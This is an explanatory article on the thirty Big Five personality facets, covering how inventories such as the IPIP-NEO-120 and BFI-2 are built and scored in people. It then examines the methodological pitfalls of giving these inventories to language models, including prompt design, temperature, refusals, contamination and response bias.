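# Measuring and Steering the Thirty Big Five Facets in Language Models

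## The five domains, the thirty facets and how they are scored in people

The Big Five is a model of personality that describes people by five broad traits, which psychologists call domains: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each domain covers a wide range of habits, so the most detailed version in common use divides each one into six narrower traits, called facets, for thirty in all. People get their scores from an inventory, a questionnaire of short statements (items) that they rate on a scale. A person's thirty facet scores make up their facet profile.

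Researchers now give the same inventories to language models to measure the character a model shows, and use facets to specify the character they want it to have. Both uses inherit the strengths and faults of instruments that psychologists built for people.

The five domains are traits that people have to varying degrees. Openness covers imagination, curiosity and a taste for art and ideas. Conscientiousness covers order, diligence and self-control. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy, and agreeableness covers trust, kindness and cooperation. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxiety, anger, sadness and other negative emotions.

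### Where the hierarchy came from

The domains came from studies of adjectives. In the 1930s Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected dictionary words for describing people. Such work assumes that a language has words for the differences its speakers care about. Later researchers asked volunteers to rate themselves, or people they knew, on long lists of these words. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together, and repeatedly found five groups. *Bottom Up Construction of a Personality Taxonomy* points out that nobody ever analysed ratings on the full list of words, and that the choices researchers make when shortening the list can change which groups appear.

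Facets have a different origin. The psychologists Paul Costa and Robert McCrae drew theirs from a review of the personality literature and then tested them with questionnaires. Their 1985 NEO Personality Inventory had facets only for neuroticism, extraversion and openness (the N, E and O of its name). The 1992 revision, the NEO PI-R, added facets for agreeableness and conscientiousness, bringing the total to thirty. *Domains and facets* (Costa and McCrae, 1995) describes the result as a hierarchy in which narrow traits combine to define broad ones.

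The NEO PI-R is a commercial product. Its free counterparts use items from the public-domain International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) and measure close equivalents of its thirty facets, some under different names.

| Domain | Facet (IPIP name) | NEO PI-R name, if different | People who score high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety | | worry, fear the worst |
| | Anger | Angry Hostility | lose their temper easily |
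| | Depression | | often feel low, dislike themselves |
| | Self-Consciousness | | shrink from strangers and attention |
| | Immoderation | Impulsiveness | binge, give in to cravings |
| | Vulnerability | | panic under pressure |
| Extraversion | Friendliness | Warmth | make friends easily |
| | Gregariousness | | enjoy crowds and large parties |
| | Assertiveness | | take charge, lead others |
| | Activity Level | Activity | keep busy, always on the go |
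| | Excitement-Seeking | | want thrills and adventure |
| | Cheerfulness | Positive Emotions | have fun, see the bright side |
| Openness | Imagination | Fantasy | daydream, picture things vividly |
| | Artistic Interests | Aesthetics | care about art, poetry and beauty |
| | Emotionality | Feelings | feel emotions strongly and notice them |
| | Adventurousness | Actions | like variety and change |
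| | Intellect | Ideas | enjoy abstract ideas and hard reading |
| | Liberalism | Values | vote liberal, doubt moral absolutes |
| Agreeableness | Trust | | assume good intentions |
| | Morality | Straightforwardness | do not cheat or use people |
| | Altruism | | like helping, care how others feel |
| | Cooperation | Compliance | avoid fights, insults and revenge |
| | Modesty | | do not think themselves better than others |
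| | Sympathy | Tender-Mindedness | feel for the poor and unlucky |
| Conscientiousness | Self-Efficacy | Competence | get things done well |
| | Orderliness | Order | keep things tidy |
| | Dutifulness | | keep promises, follow rules |
| | Achievement-Striving | | work hard, do more than they must |
| | Self-Discipline | | start tasks promptly, carry out plans |
| | Cautiousness | Deliberation | think before they act |

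Some of the facet labels are misleading. Emotionality is about awareness of feelings, so a calm person can score high on it. Morality is mostly about fair dealing. Liberalism in the short IPIP form is close to a political measure, because two of its four items are about voting for liberal or conservative candidates.

### The inventories

The NEO PI-R has 240 items, eight for each facet. Lewis Goldberg, who presented the IPIP in 1996, built a free counterpart, the IPIP-NEO-300, from IPIP items whose answers tracked one NEO PI-R facet score more closely than any other. It has ten items per facet, which makes it even longer than the original and inconvenient in any study that uses several questionnaires.

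Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, therefore cut it to 120 items, four per facet. He repeatedly removed from each scale the item that correlated least with the rest, then read the remaining items and replaced near-duplicates. For example, the Adventurousness scale still had both "Dislike changes" and "Don't like the idea of change", so he replaced the second with an item about variety and routine.

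The Big Five Inventory, or BFI-44, dates from 1991. Its items are short phrases built around adjectives that expert judges had matched to the five domains, and researchers normally score it by domain. Christopher Soto and Oliver John later built ten facet scales from its items, with limited success because the items weren't written to measure facets. In 2017 they presented a successor with fifteen facets, three per domain, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*. They also renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness", the latter because lay readers often take openness to mean sociability. Colby College's official page, *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, permits free use in research.

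| Inventory | Items | Items per domain | Facets | Items per facet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEO PI-R | 240 | 48 | 30 | 8 |
| IPIP-NEO-300 | 300 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| IPIP-NEO-120 | 120 | 24 | 30 | 4 |
| BFI-2 | 60 | 12 | 15 | 4 |
| BFI-44 | 44 | 8 to 10 | none by design | – |

Researchers can check a personality only at the level of detail their inventory measures. If they describe a character in thirty facets but measure it with domain scores from the BFI-44, they have checked only the five domains.

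### Scoring one facet by hand

Take Assertiveness in the IPIP-NEO-120. Its four items are "Take charge", "Try to lead others", "Take control of things" and "Wait for others to lead the way". Respondents rate each one from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). The first three items are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement counts towards the trait. "Wait for others to lead the way" is reverse-keyed: agreement counts against the trait, so the scorer replaces a rating *r* with 6 − *r* before adding it in. (Johnson did not insist on a balance of the two kinds, and a few facets have only one.)

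If someone answers 4, 3, 5 and 2, and the fourth item is reverse-scored, its rating becomes 6 − 2 = 4. The facet score is then 4 + 3 + 5 + 4 = 16, on a range from 4 to 20. Without the reversal, the score would be 14.

Whether 16 is high depends on how other people answer. *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality (IPIP-NEO-120)* (Kajonius and Johnson, 2019) reports norms from 320,128 Americans. The mean for Assertiveness was 14.56 and the standard deviation was 3.43, so a score of 16 is (16 − 14.56) / 3.43 = 0.42 standard deviations above average. The mistaken 14 would be slightly below average.

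The norms matter even more for comparing facets with each other. A raw score of 14 is about one standard deviation below the mean for Altruism (16.72) and more than one above it for Depression (9.35). The norms come from volunteers who wanted feedback on their personality, and they may not represent the country as a whole. Kajonius and Johnson suspect that such people score unusually high on Altruism, Intellect and Emotionality.

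A domain score is the sum or the average of its six facet scores.

### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable to the extent that it is free of random error. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how strongly the answers to the items of one scale move together. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, the standardised form is

α = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

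Alpha rises when the items correlate more strongly and when there are more of them. Four items with an average correlation of 0.43 give an alpha of 0.75, and ten such items would give 0.88. A four-item facet scale therefore has a lower alpha than a 24-item domain scale if their items correlate equally well. Among 619,150 people who took the IPIP-NEO-120 online, Johnson found alphas between 0.81 and 0.90 for the domains. Facet alphas ranged from 0.63 for Liberalism to 0.88 for Cautiousness, with a mean of about 0.75.

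Alpha gives the standard error of one person's score, which is the standard deviation times √(1 − α). With the norms from Kajonius and Johnson, this is 1.3 points for Assertiveness and 2.0 for Liberalism. A 95% band around one person's Liberalism score therefore extends about four points in each direction on a scale that spans only sixteen. Johnson considered the facet scales good enough for research but advised against using them for important decisions about individuals.

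Vispoel, Hong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in the largest recent check, *A Comprehensive Multivariate Generalizability Theory-Based Analysis of Responses to the IPIP-NEO-120*. They analysed answers from 447,500 people with methods that separate real differences between respondents from measurement error. Domain scores were generally more accurate than facet scores, and facets of the same domain (sibling facets) overlapped more than their raw correlations suggest.

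Random noise in two scales weakens the correlation between them, so facets of the same domain are more closely related than their observed correlations suggest. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by √(α₁α₂), where α₁ and α₂ are the alphas of the two scales. In one of Soto and John's samples, Sociability and Assertiveness correlated at 0.54, with alphas of 0.85 and 0.78. The corrected correlation is 0.66.

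A scale is valid if it measures the trait it is named after. A high alpha doesn't prove this, since four rewordings of one question would also have a very high alpha. One kind of evidence for validity is agreement with other measures of the same trait, called convergent validity. Johnson's four-item facet scales correlate on average at 0.66 with the NEO PI-R scales they imitate, or 0.91 after correcting for measurement error. This is a fairly lenient test, since the same people describe themselves on both scales. When Johnson compared 160 people's own answers with ratings by their acquaintances, the average facet correlation was 0.34, ranging from 0.61 for Depression to 0.09 for Morality.

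Discriminant validity means that a measure agrees less with measures of different traits than with other measures of the same trait. For facets, this is hardest to show within a domain. Soto and John had 184 students rated by a friend, partner or other peer. Students' scores on a facet correlated at 0.49 with the peer's rating of that facet, 0.32 with the peer's ratings of other facets in the same domain, and 0.10 with the peer's ratings of facets in other domains. So peers can tell facets within a domain apart, though much less sharply than facets from different domains.

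### What facets add to a domain score

Two invented people, scored on the IPIP-NEO-120, show what a domain average can hide.

| | Friendliness | Gregariousness | Assertiveness | Activity Level | Excitement-Seeking | Cheerfulness | Extraversion (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person A | 19 | 18 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 14 |
| Person B | 9 | 8 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 13 | 14 |

Both people score slightly above the extraversion average of 13.69, but Person A is warm and never takes the lead, while Person B runs meetings and skips the party afterwards. An inventory that reports only domain scores would not distinguish them. Differences this large are unusual because facets of the same domain correlate, but smaller ones are common.

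A domain average can also hide differences between groups. In Soto and John's samples, women reported more aesthetic sensitivity than men, while men reported more intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. All three are facets of openness, so these opposite differences partly offset each other in the domain average.

Vispoel and colleagues found that, statistically, 28 of the 30 facet scales added information to their domain scores. How useful that information is depends on what it predicts. Soto and John collected data on twenty outcomes for their students: ten kinds of everyday behaviour over six months, six scales of psychological well-being, and four qualities rated by peers. On average, the five BFI-2 domains explained 27% of the differences between students in these outcomes, while the fifteen facets explained 33%.

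Some researchers have objected to these results because more predictors will always fit better, if only by chance. Soto and John reply that the ten facet scales drawn from the old BFI explained just 27%, no more than the five domains of the new inventory, so the quality of the scales must matter more than their number. That is a fair point, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because applying the standard correction for the number of predictors to their averages roughly halves the gain.

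The gain also varies by type of behaviour. For conformity, such as obeying rules, facets raised the explained share from 25% to 36%, largely because respectful students conformed more and sociable ones less. For benevolence, they raised it only from 30% to 32%. The behaviour was self-reported, so the facets partly predict how people describe themselves on another form.

### The dispute over the list

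This does not settle which facets exist or how many there are. Costa and McCrae conceded that choosing six per domain was somewhat arbitrary and that a domain might have more or fewer. They defended six as a compromise between covering everything and keeping the list intelligible.

When Kajonius and Johnson let the thirty facets group freely, they found five clear factors, but counted four facets that were tied more strongly to another domain than to their own. Assertiveness and Activity Level went mostly with conscientiousness, Emotionality went with neuroticism, and Trust went very slightly more with extraversion. By their own figures, Self-Consciousness should also be on the list. It is assigned to neuroticism, but its loading (the strength of its tie to a factor) was −0.64 on extraversion and only 0.22 on neuroticism.

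They then tested each domain with its six assigned facets. Modesty loaded only 0.13 on agreeableness, while Self-Discipline loaded 0.99 on conscientiousness, which makes it hard to distinguish from the domain itself. A domain average gives these two facets the same weight as any other.

Several rival lists are shorter. In 2007 DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson ran a factor analysis on 75 facets from two earlier schemes and found two large clusters in each domain, which they called aspects:

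- volatility and withdrawal in neuroticism
- enthusiasm and assertiveness in extraversion
- intellect and openness in openness
- compassion and politeness in agreeableness
- industriousness and orderliness in conscientiousness

The IPIP offers ten-item scales for these aspects, with alphas such as 0.85 for volatility and 0.75 for politeness. Enthusiasm and assertiveness alone would separate Person A from Person B, so such pairs are somewhat weak evidence for using thirty facets in particular.

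Soto and John chose three facets per domain because, on their reading of the literature, only two to four replicate across the competing schemes. Their fifteen facets fit the domains much more cleanly than the thirty do. In both validation samples, every facet loaded most strongly on its own domain, at 0.67 or higher. The structure also held in a Dutch version in 2019, the only replication that FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies lists under *The next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*. The fit is cleaner partly because Soto and John left out excitement-seeking, modesty, deliberation and impulsivity, on the grounds that these lie towards the edges of their domains. They still consider these traits important, and anyone studying a character's recklessness or vanity will need them.

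The best evidence for the thirty-facet list is still the finding that 28 of its 30 scales add information beyond the five domains. This is evidence against measuring only the five domains, but it doesn't show that thirty facets are better than fifteen or ten.

HEXACO, another model from adjective research, has six domains and 24 facets. Its extra domain, honesty-humility, includes sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. Kajonius and Johnson suggest that Modesty may fit so badly under agreeableness because it belongs in a domain like this one. Another possible explanation they give is that few people will agree that they are better than others, so answers to the item vary little. The same name can also refer to different traits in different models. Emotionality is a facet of openness in the IPIP list, but in HEXACO it is a whole domain, close to neuroticism.

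Even the number of domains has been challenged. If one underlying quantity drives two measures, they should rise and fall together. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* applies this test to about 618,000 sets of answers to the IPIP-NEO-120, finds violations visible to the naked eye, and concludes that the inventory does not rest on five single dimensions.

*Bottom Up Construction of a Personality Taxonomy* raises a more basic problem: psychologists have never agreed on criteria for what makes a trait a facet rather than an aspect or a domain. The hierarchy also continues below facets, to narrower traits that psychologists call nuances. Many single questionnaire items capture a nuance, because they carry stable information that they share with no other item. There are probably thousands of nuances.

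## Giving a personality inventory to a language model

Researchers give a language model a questionnaire through prompts. A typical prompt contains an instruction, one item, the answer scale and sometimes a persona (a character for the model to play). A program converts the model's output into a rating, and researchers then score the ratings as they would a person's. They have to make choices that rarely arise with paper forms, and many of these choices change the scores.

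### Writing the prompt

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of the procedure in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. In one prompt, they tell the model to respond in a way that matches a short biography of someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. In the same prompt, they then give the item "I value cooperation over competition" and ask how accurately this describes "you", from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate).

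Without a persona, it is less clear who "you" refers to. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) told six small models to respond as if they were a human taking a personality test. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) presented each item as a statement about the model itself. These are different questions, because a model that imitates a human test-taker may report a typical person's worries, which are little evidence of how it writes as an assistant.

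The order of the answer options also affects the ratings. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* therefore uses two versions of each prompt, one with the options running from high to low and one with them reversed. Sandhan and colleagues tried three orders and found that GPT-4-Turbo gave the same rating in all three for 45% of items, and Llama-3.1-8B for 8%. Response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content, would produce changes like these.

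Other work is more reassuring. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes a test by Huang and colleagues of 2,500 combinations of instruction, item wording, language, option labels and option order. Sandhan and colleagues cite Huang's team as finding the scores largely robust. Both results could be right if changes in single answers mostly cancel out in a domain average. Such changes have much less room to cancel out in a facet score, which is based on only four items.

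### One item at a time, or one conversation

People usually fill in a whole inventory at one sitting. A model works only from its context, the text supplied with the question, so researchers must decide whether to give each item a fresh context or use one running conversation that includes the earlier items and answers.

Serapio-García and colleagues gave each item in a fresh context so that no item could influence another. Sandhan and colleagues object that real users talk to models in conversations, where earlier exchanges influence later answers. They gave 120 IPIP items to seven models both ways, with three runs per condition. Answers usually agreed more across runs when the items were given in one conversation. For example, when the runs differed in the order of the answer options, GPT-4-Turbo's share of identical ratings was 45% in fresh contexts and 91% in a conversation. But when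 the runs differed in the wording of the instruction, the share was 53% in fresh contexts and 33% in a conversation.

Some of the extra agreement may come from models copying their earlier answers. To test this, Sandhan and colleagues replaced all the earlier answers in the conversation with option C, the neutral one, which models otherwise chose only two or three times in 120 items. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely. The last two models' profiles also shifted when the items were grouped by trait. Few real conversations contain a hundred identical answers, so the test exaggerates the effect, but it shows that answers in a running conversation are not independent measurements.

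The best argument for the running conversation is a comparison with human judgement. Sandhan and colleagues had two models play 32 fictional characters whom people had already rated on the Big Five. Keeping the conversation reduced the average error from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo. These gains are small, given that random answers had an error of 8.21.

These models are old, but newer models still show order effects. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests that these effects depend on a model's internals and vary across models, releases and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation). A researcher who checks item order on one model therefore can't assume the result holds for its successor.

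### Turning the output into a rating

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers with access to these probabilities can directly compare those for "1" to "5". Otherwise, they let the model write an answer and search the answer for a number.

Suppose the probabilities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.25. Taking the most likely option gives a 4 every time, while the probability-weighted average is 3.75. If the model samples its answer at random, the odds of each rating depend on the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 1 the average rating is still 3.75, but at 2 it drops to 3.43. As the temperature rises further, the five options become almost equally likely and the average approaches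 3.

This may explain some of what Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou found when they gave the BFI-2 to their six models at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. As temperature rose, neuroticism fell (a correlation of −0.59) and extraversion increased (0.50), while the other three domains did not change significantly. They draw a parallel with research on creativity in people. A simpler explanation would be that high temperatures move scores towards 3, the middle of the scale, which would fit the results if neuroticism started above 3 and extraversion below it. Each model answered only once at each temperature, so chance may also have played a part.

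Sandhan and colleagues ran the same fresh-context test three times at a temperature of 0, which should make a model choose its most likely answer every time. Three models gave identical ratings on every item, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on only 87% of items and GPT-4-Turbo on 84%.

Repeating one prompt measures only how much scores vary between runs of that prompt. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play personas in repeated conversations and found that about 5.5% of the variance in self-reports lay between conversations. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that scores were highly volatile and shifted with changes in the input. A score can easily stay stable when a prompt is repeated but change when it is reworded, so a study needs to both repeat and reword its prompts.

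### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some replies contain no rating, since the model may refuse, explain that it is an AI or start a long sentence. Meng and Chen (2026), whose *PsyAgent* system gives models Big Five personas, ask for a single digit and record the first standalone digit from 1 to 5 in the reply, or a 3 if there isn't one. They also limit each reply to four tokens, so a model that opens with a polite phrase may be cut off before it gives a number.

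The default pulls scores to the middle. If a share *f* of the answers on a scale is unreadable and the readable ones average *m*, the recorded average is

(1 − *f*) *m* + 3*f*

Reverse-keying doesn't change an unreadable answer scored as 3, because 6 − 3 is also 3. In Meng and Chen's tests, the share of unreadable answers ranged from 0.09% for Llama-3.3-70B to 1.91% for OLMo-1B. Even at the higher rate, an average of 4.50 only falls to 4.47. The effect is probably negligible for their results, which they scored on the five domains.

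It can be much larger for a single facet. In the worked example above, the Assertiveness score was 16. If the answer of 5 to "Take control of things" had been unreadable, the default would have cut the score to 14, from above the human average to below it. Refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly across the inventory. For example, a model might well decline the two Liberalism items about voting. Its score on that facet would then have to lie between 8 and 16, whatever its other two answers were.

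A 3 is also not neutral by human standards. A model whose answers were all unreadable, and so scored as 3, would get 12 on every facet of the IPIP-NEO-120. That is well below the American average for Altruism and above the average for Depression, so the model would look unusually selfish and somewhat depressed.

It is safer to leave out unreadable items, average the rest and report how many are missing from each facet. Another option is constrained decoding, which restricts the model's output to one of the permitted ratings. Serapio-García and colleagues used it for every model family except PaLM, where they could read the probabilities directly. Constrained decoding removes unreadable answers but also hides refusals, since a model that would have declined the question has to give a rating anyway.

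### Who counts as the respondent

Reliability and validity statistics such as alpha depend on differences between respondents. One set of answers from one model contains no such differences, so researchers need a source of variation.

Researchers can give the inventory to one model repeatedly. AI Psychometrics Lab, a self-published project, does this with current models and the IPIP-NEO-120, using a fresh context each time, and describes their typical profiles. Such data show how steady a model's scores are, but Cronbach's alpha is not a useful measure of this. If the prompt never changes and every item has its own context, the ratings vary independently, so alpha will be close to zero even for a model whose scores hardly change.

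Researchers can also compare many models, whose answers differ because of their training. This design is the relevant one for claims that one model is more agreeable than another. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) ask whether Big Five inventories capture such differences. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff tested 56 models and attribute the differences between them mainly to response bias. Fifty-six is a small sample for personality research, and models from the same developer are not fully independent, because they often share data and methods.

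Finally, one model can play many personas. The variation then comes mostly from the persona descriptions, and a high alpha means the model answers related items consistently for each character. It does not show that the model has a personality of its own, since a novelist who filled in the inventory for fifty characters could also produce a high alpha.

| Respondents | Why their answers differ | What the data can show |
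| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, asked repeatedly | random sampling, and prompt wording if it changes | how stable this model's scores are |
| Many models | training, size and developer | whether the inventory distinguishes models |
| Many personas played by one model | the persona descriptions | whether the model portrays characters consistently |

### Reliability and validity across 18 models

Serapio-García and colleagues used 50 short biographies from a dialogue dataset as personas. They combined each persona with five ways of introducing an item and five phrasings of the answer scale, which gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent answered 419 items from the IPIP-NEO-300, the BFI-44 and eleven outside scales, for 523,750 answers per model.

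Their 18 models came from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The newest dates from August 2024, so they must have added it in a later version of the 2023 preprint. St John's College, Cambridge, reports in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025.

The main comparison was between base models, which have only learned to continue text, and instruction-tuned models, which have had further training in following instructions. Serapio-García and colleagues checked three properties at the level of the five domains:

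- **Reliability:** alpha and two related indices had to reach 0.70.
- **Convergent validity:** scores for the same domain on the IPIP-NEO-300 and the BFI-44 had to correlate at 0.60 or more.
- **Discriminant validity:** this correlation had to exceed the correlations between different domains by at least 0.40 on average.

The preprint gives these figures for twelve of the models. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

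| Model | Instruction-tuned | Alpha, lowest to highest domain | Convergent correlation | Discriminant gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 62B | no | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | yes | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | yes | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | yes | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | no | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
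| Llama 2-Chat 7B | yes | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | yes | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | yes | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 or 0.82 | 0.42 or 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | yes | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | yes | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.43 or 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

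Instruction tuning made the biggest difference. None of the base models passed, and the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters did far better than the base version with 70 billion. Among instruction-tuned models of one family, larger ones generally did better. Discriminant validity was the hardest test. GPT-3.5 Turbo had excellent alphas, but its scores on different domains correlated at 0.55 on average, so they were partly redundant. For each of two models, the preprint reports two different gaps, one above the 0.40 threshold and one below, so it's unclear whether those models passed.

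The eleven outside scales measured positive and negative emotion, four kinds of aggression, three personal values and two aspects of creative self-image. Agreeable people, for example, report less aggression, and conscientious people value achievement more. Larger instruction-tuned models mostly reproduced these patterns. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with conformity and 0.59 with security. The trend with size was less regular here, and the smallest Llama 2-Chat model reproduced the link between conscientiousness and achievement better than the larger ones.

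These results are good evidence that the larger tuned models can answer consistently in character, but weaker evidence of anything beyond that. Several biographies practically state a trait. One character is "usually very shy", and people notice how organised another is. A model that applies such a description to every questionnaire will produce correlations between the questionnaires.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 1,250, because each of the 50 biographies appears 25 times with minor changes in wording, and at least two are near-copies of others. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves say that this variation is not random enough for a proper factor analysis. The same objection applies to significance tests that treat the sample as 1,250 separate respondents.

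They recognised that comparing questionnaires with other questionnaires might inflate the results, so they also had four models write social media posts. Inventory scores correlated at 0.67 on average with software ratings of the posts, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But the prompts for this test included trait adjectives that shaped both the answers and the posts, so it mainly tests whether a model follows a description across two tasks.

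The study did not validate the thirty facets, although the IPIP-NEO-300 has a scale for each one. High domain alphas don't show that the facet scales are reliable, because each domain has 60 items, and 60 items reach an alpha of 0.95 with an average correlation of only 0.24. Four items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.56. Items within one facet probably correlate more strongly than that, but this still needs to be tested.

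### Memorised inventories

Psychologists publish their inventories, and language models train on text from the internet. A model's training data may therefore include the items, the scoring key and many articles about typical results, which researchers call contamination.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for contamination in 21 models using four inventories, including the BFI-44. They did not test any IPIP-NEO inventory, but the IPIP-NEO items are in the public domain and easy to find online, so models have probably been exposed to them too.

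Models were poor at reciting BFI-44 items word for word from the item number, partly because some paraphrased them or refused on copyright grounds. When Han and colleagues hid one key word in each item, the models supplied it 36% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 82% of the time. Models were nearly perfect at naming an item's domain. Eleven of the 21 models converted answer options to scores without error, including on reverse-keyed items.

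In the last task, the prompt named the domain and a target score, and the model had to choose the answer that would produce that score. The average error on the BFI-44 was 0.35 points on the five-point scale. The three GPT-5 models and two of the Qwen3 models made no errors.

Some of this reflects understanding rather than memory. Anyone who understands English can guess that "is talkative" belongs to extraversion, and a model can work out a reverse-keyed score from the meaning of the item. Han and colleagues would have needed to set the same tasks with newly written items to separate the two. The missing-word test is better evidence of memorisation, though some of those words are guessable too.

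A model that recognises a scale can give matching answers to all its items. This raises alpha and, if the model knows two inventories, the correlation between them. A model told to be highly extraverted can choose the answers that score highest without becoming any more talkative in conversation. A model might also reproduce a profile it has read about without being asked to. Han and colleagues showed that models have the knowledge to do these things, but did not measure how much doing so changes an ordinary score.

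Rewording the items is an obvious precaution against the model recognising them, but if a score then changes, the model may have stopped recognising the item or may simply have responded to a slightly different statement. Sandhan and colleagues compared each original item with two paraphrases in fresh contexts, and GPT-4-Turbo gave all three the same rating only 54% of the time. With identical wording, its agreement over three runs was 84%.

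## Separating traits from response bias in a model's scores

Suppose a model gives a 4 out of 5 to both "Worry about things" and "Remain calm under pressure". Both items measure neuroticism, but the second is reverse-keyed, so the first answer raises the score and the second lowers it. Together they give almost no evidence about whether the model is anxious or calm. The two 4s more likely reflect a response bias towards the upper end of the scale.

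Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used such contrasts in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* and found that models differ mainly in response bias. They scored the Big Five only by domain. Facet scales are more exposed to the problem because many of them have items of only one kind.

### A formula for one answer

Meyer and colleagues write a respondent's answer *x* to an item as

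*x* = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + ε

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), and θ is the respondent's trait level on the same scale. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias *b* is positive if the respondent leans towards the high end of the scale and negative if towards the low end, and ε is random noise.

Over many items the noise averages out. Before anyone flips the reverse-keyed answers, the two averages should be

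forward mean *F* = θ + *b*

reverse mean *R* = 2*m* − θ + *b*

A higher trait raises *F* and lowers *R*, while a higher bias raises both. Subtracting one mean from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

trait = *m* + ½(*F* − *R*)

bias = ½(*F* + *R*) − *m*

For a model with a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.4, the trait estimate is 3 + ½(0.8) = 3.4 and the bias estimate is ½(7.6) − 3 = 0.8. So the model is a little above the midpoint on the trait and adds 0.8 to every answer. Using only the forward-keyed items would give a score of 4.2, while using only the reverse-keyed items would give 6 − 3.4 = 2.6, which is below the midpoint. With equal numbers of both kinds, the bias cancels and the ordinary score is 3.4.

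The same reasoning works for a group of respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high *F* will have a low *R*, and the two means will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the same respondents will be high on both, and the correlation will be positive. In the algebra, the covariance of *F* and *R* is the variance of *b* minus the variance of θ. When trait and bias are independent and there are enough items to make noise negligible, the correlation is

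ρ = (var *b* − var θ) / (var *b* + var θ)

and the share of the variance between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ) / 2. A correlation of −1 means that bias contributes nothing, and at 0 trait and bias contribute equally.

### 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 56 instruction-tuned models, with each item in a fresh context at temperature 0. Forty-six were open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, queried in April 2026. They compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people who had taken the same inventory online. The inventory helps separate traits from response bias because 40% to 60% of the items in each domain are reverse-keyed.

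| Correlation of forward and reverse means | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 51 models whose answers varied | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.74 | +0.55 | +0.59 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

The signs are opposite in every domain. Bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and for 9% to 16% of the variation between people. (These shares are the correlations put through the formula above, so they are the same evidence in other units.)

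Five models, including Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the 30-billion-parameter TildeOpen-30b, gave the same number for all 300 items. Without them, the bias share is still between 78% and 87%.

The variance shares describe differences between models. If every model were equally agreeable, agreeableness would add nothing to the variance, and the test would miss it. Meyer and colleagues' estimates for individual models partly address this concern, because the models cluster near the trait midpoint in all five domains and spread out along the bias axis instead.

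Reverse-keyed items often contain negations, which language models handle unreliably, so misreading could in principle produce the same pattern. When Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse-keyed items with negations, the correlations changed by at most 0.08. They also doubt that the bias comes from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy should push every model towards agreement, but some models lean towards the low end of the scale. Within one inventory, a model's bias is stable in direction and size, but nobody has a good explanation of where it comes from.

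### Larger and newer models

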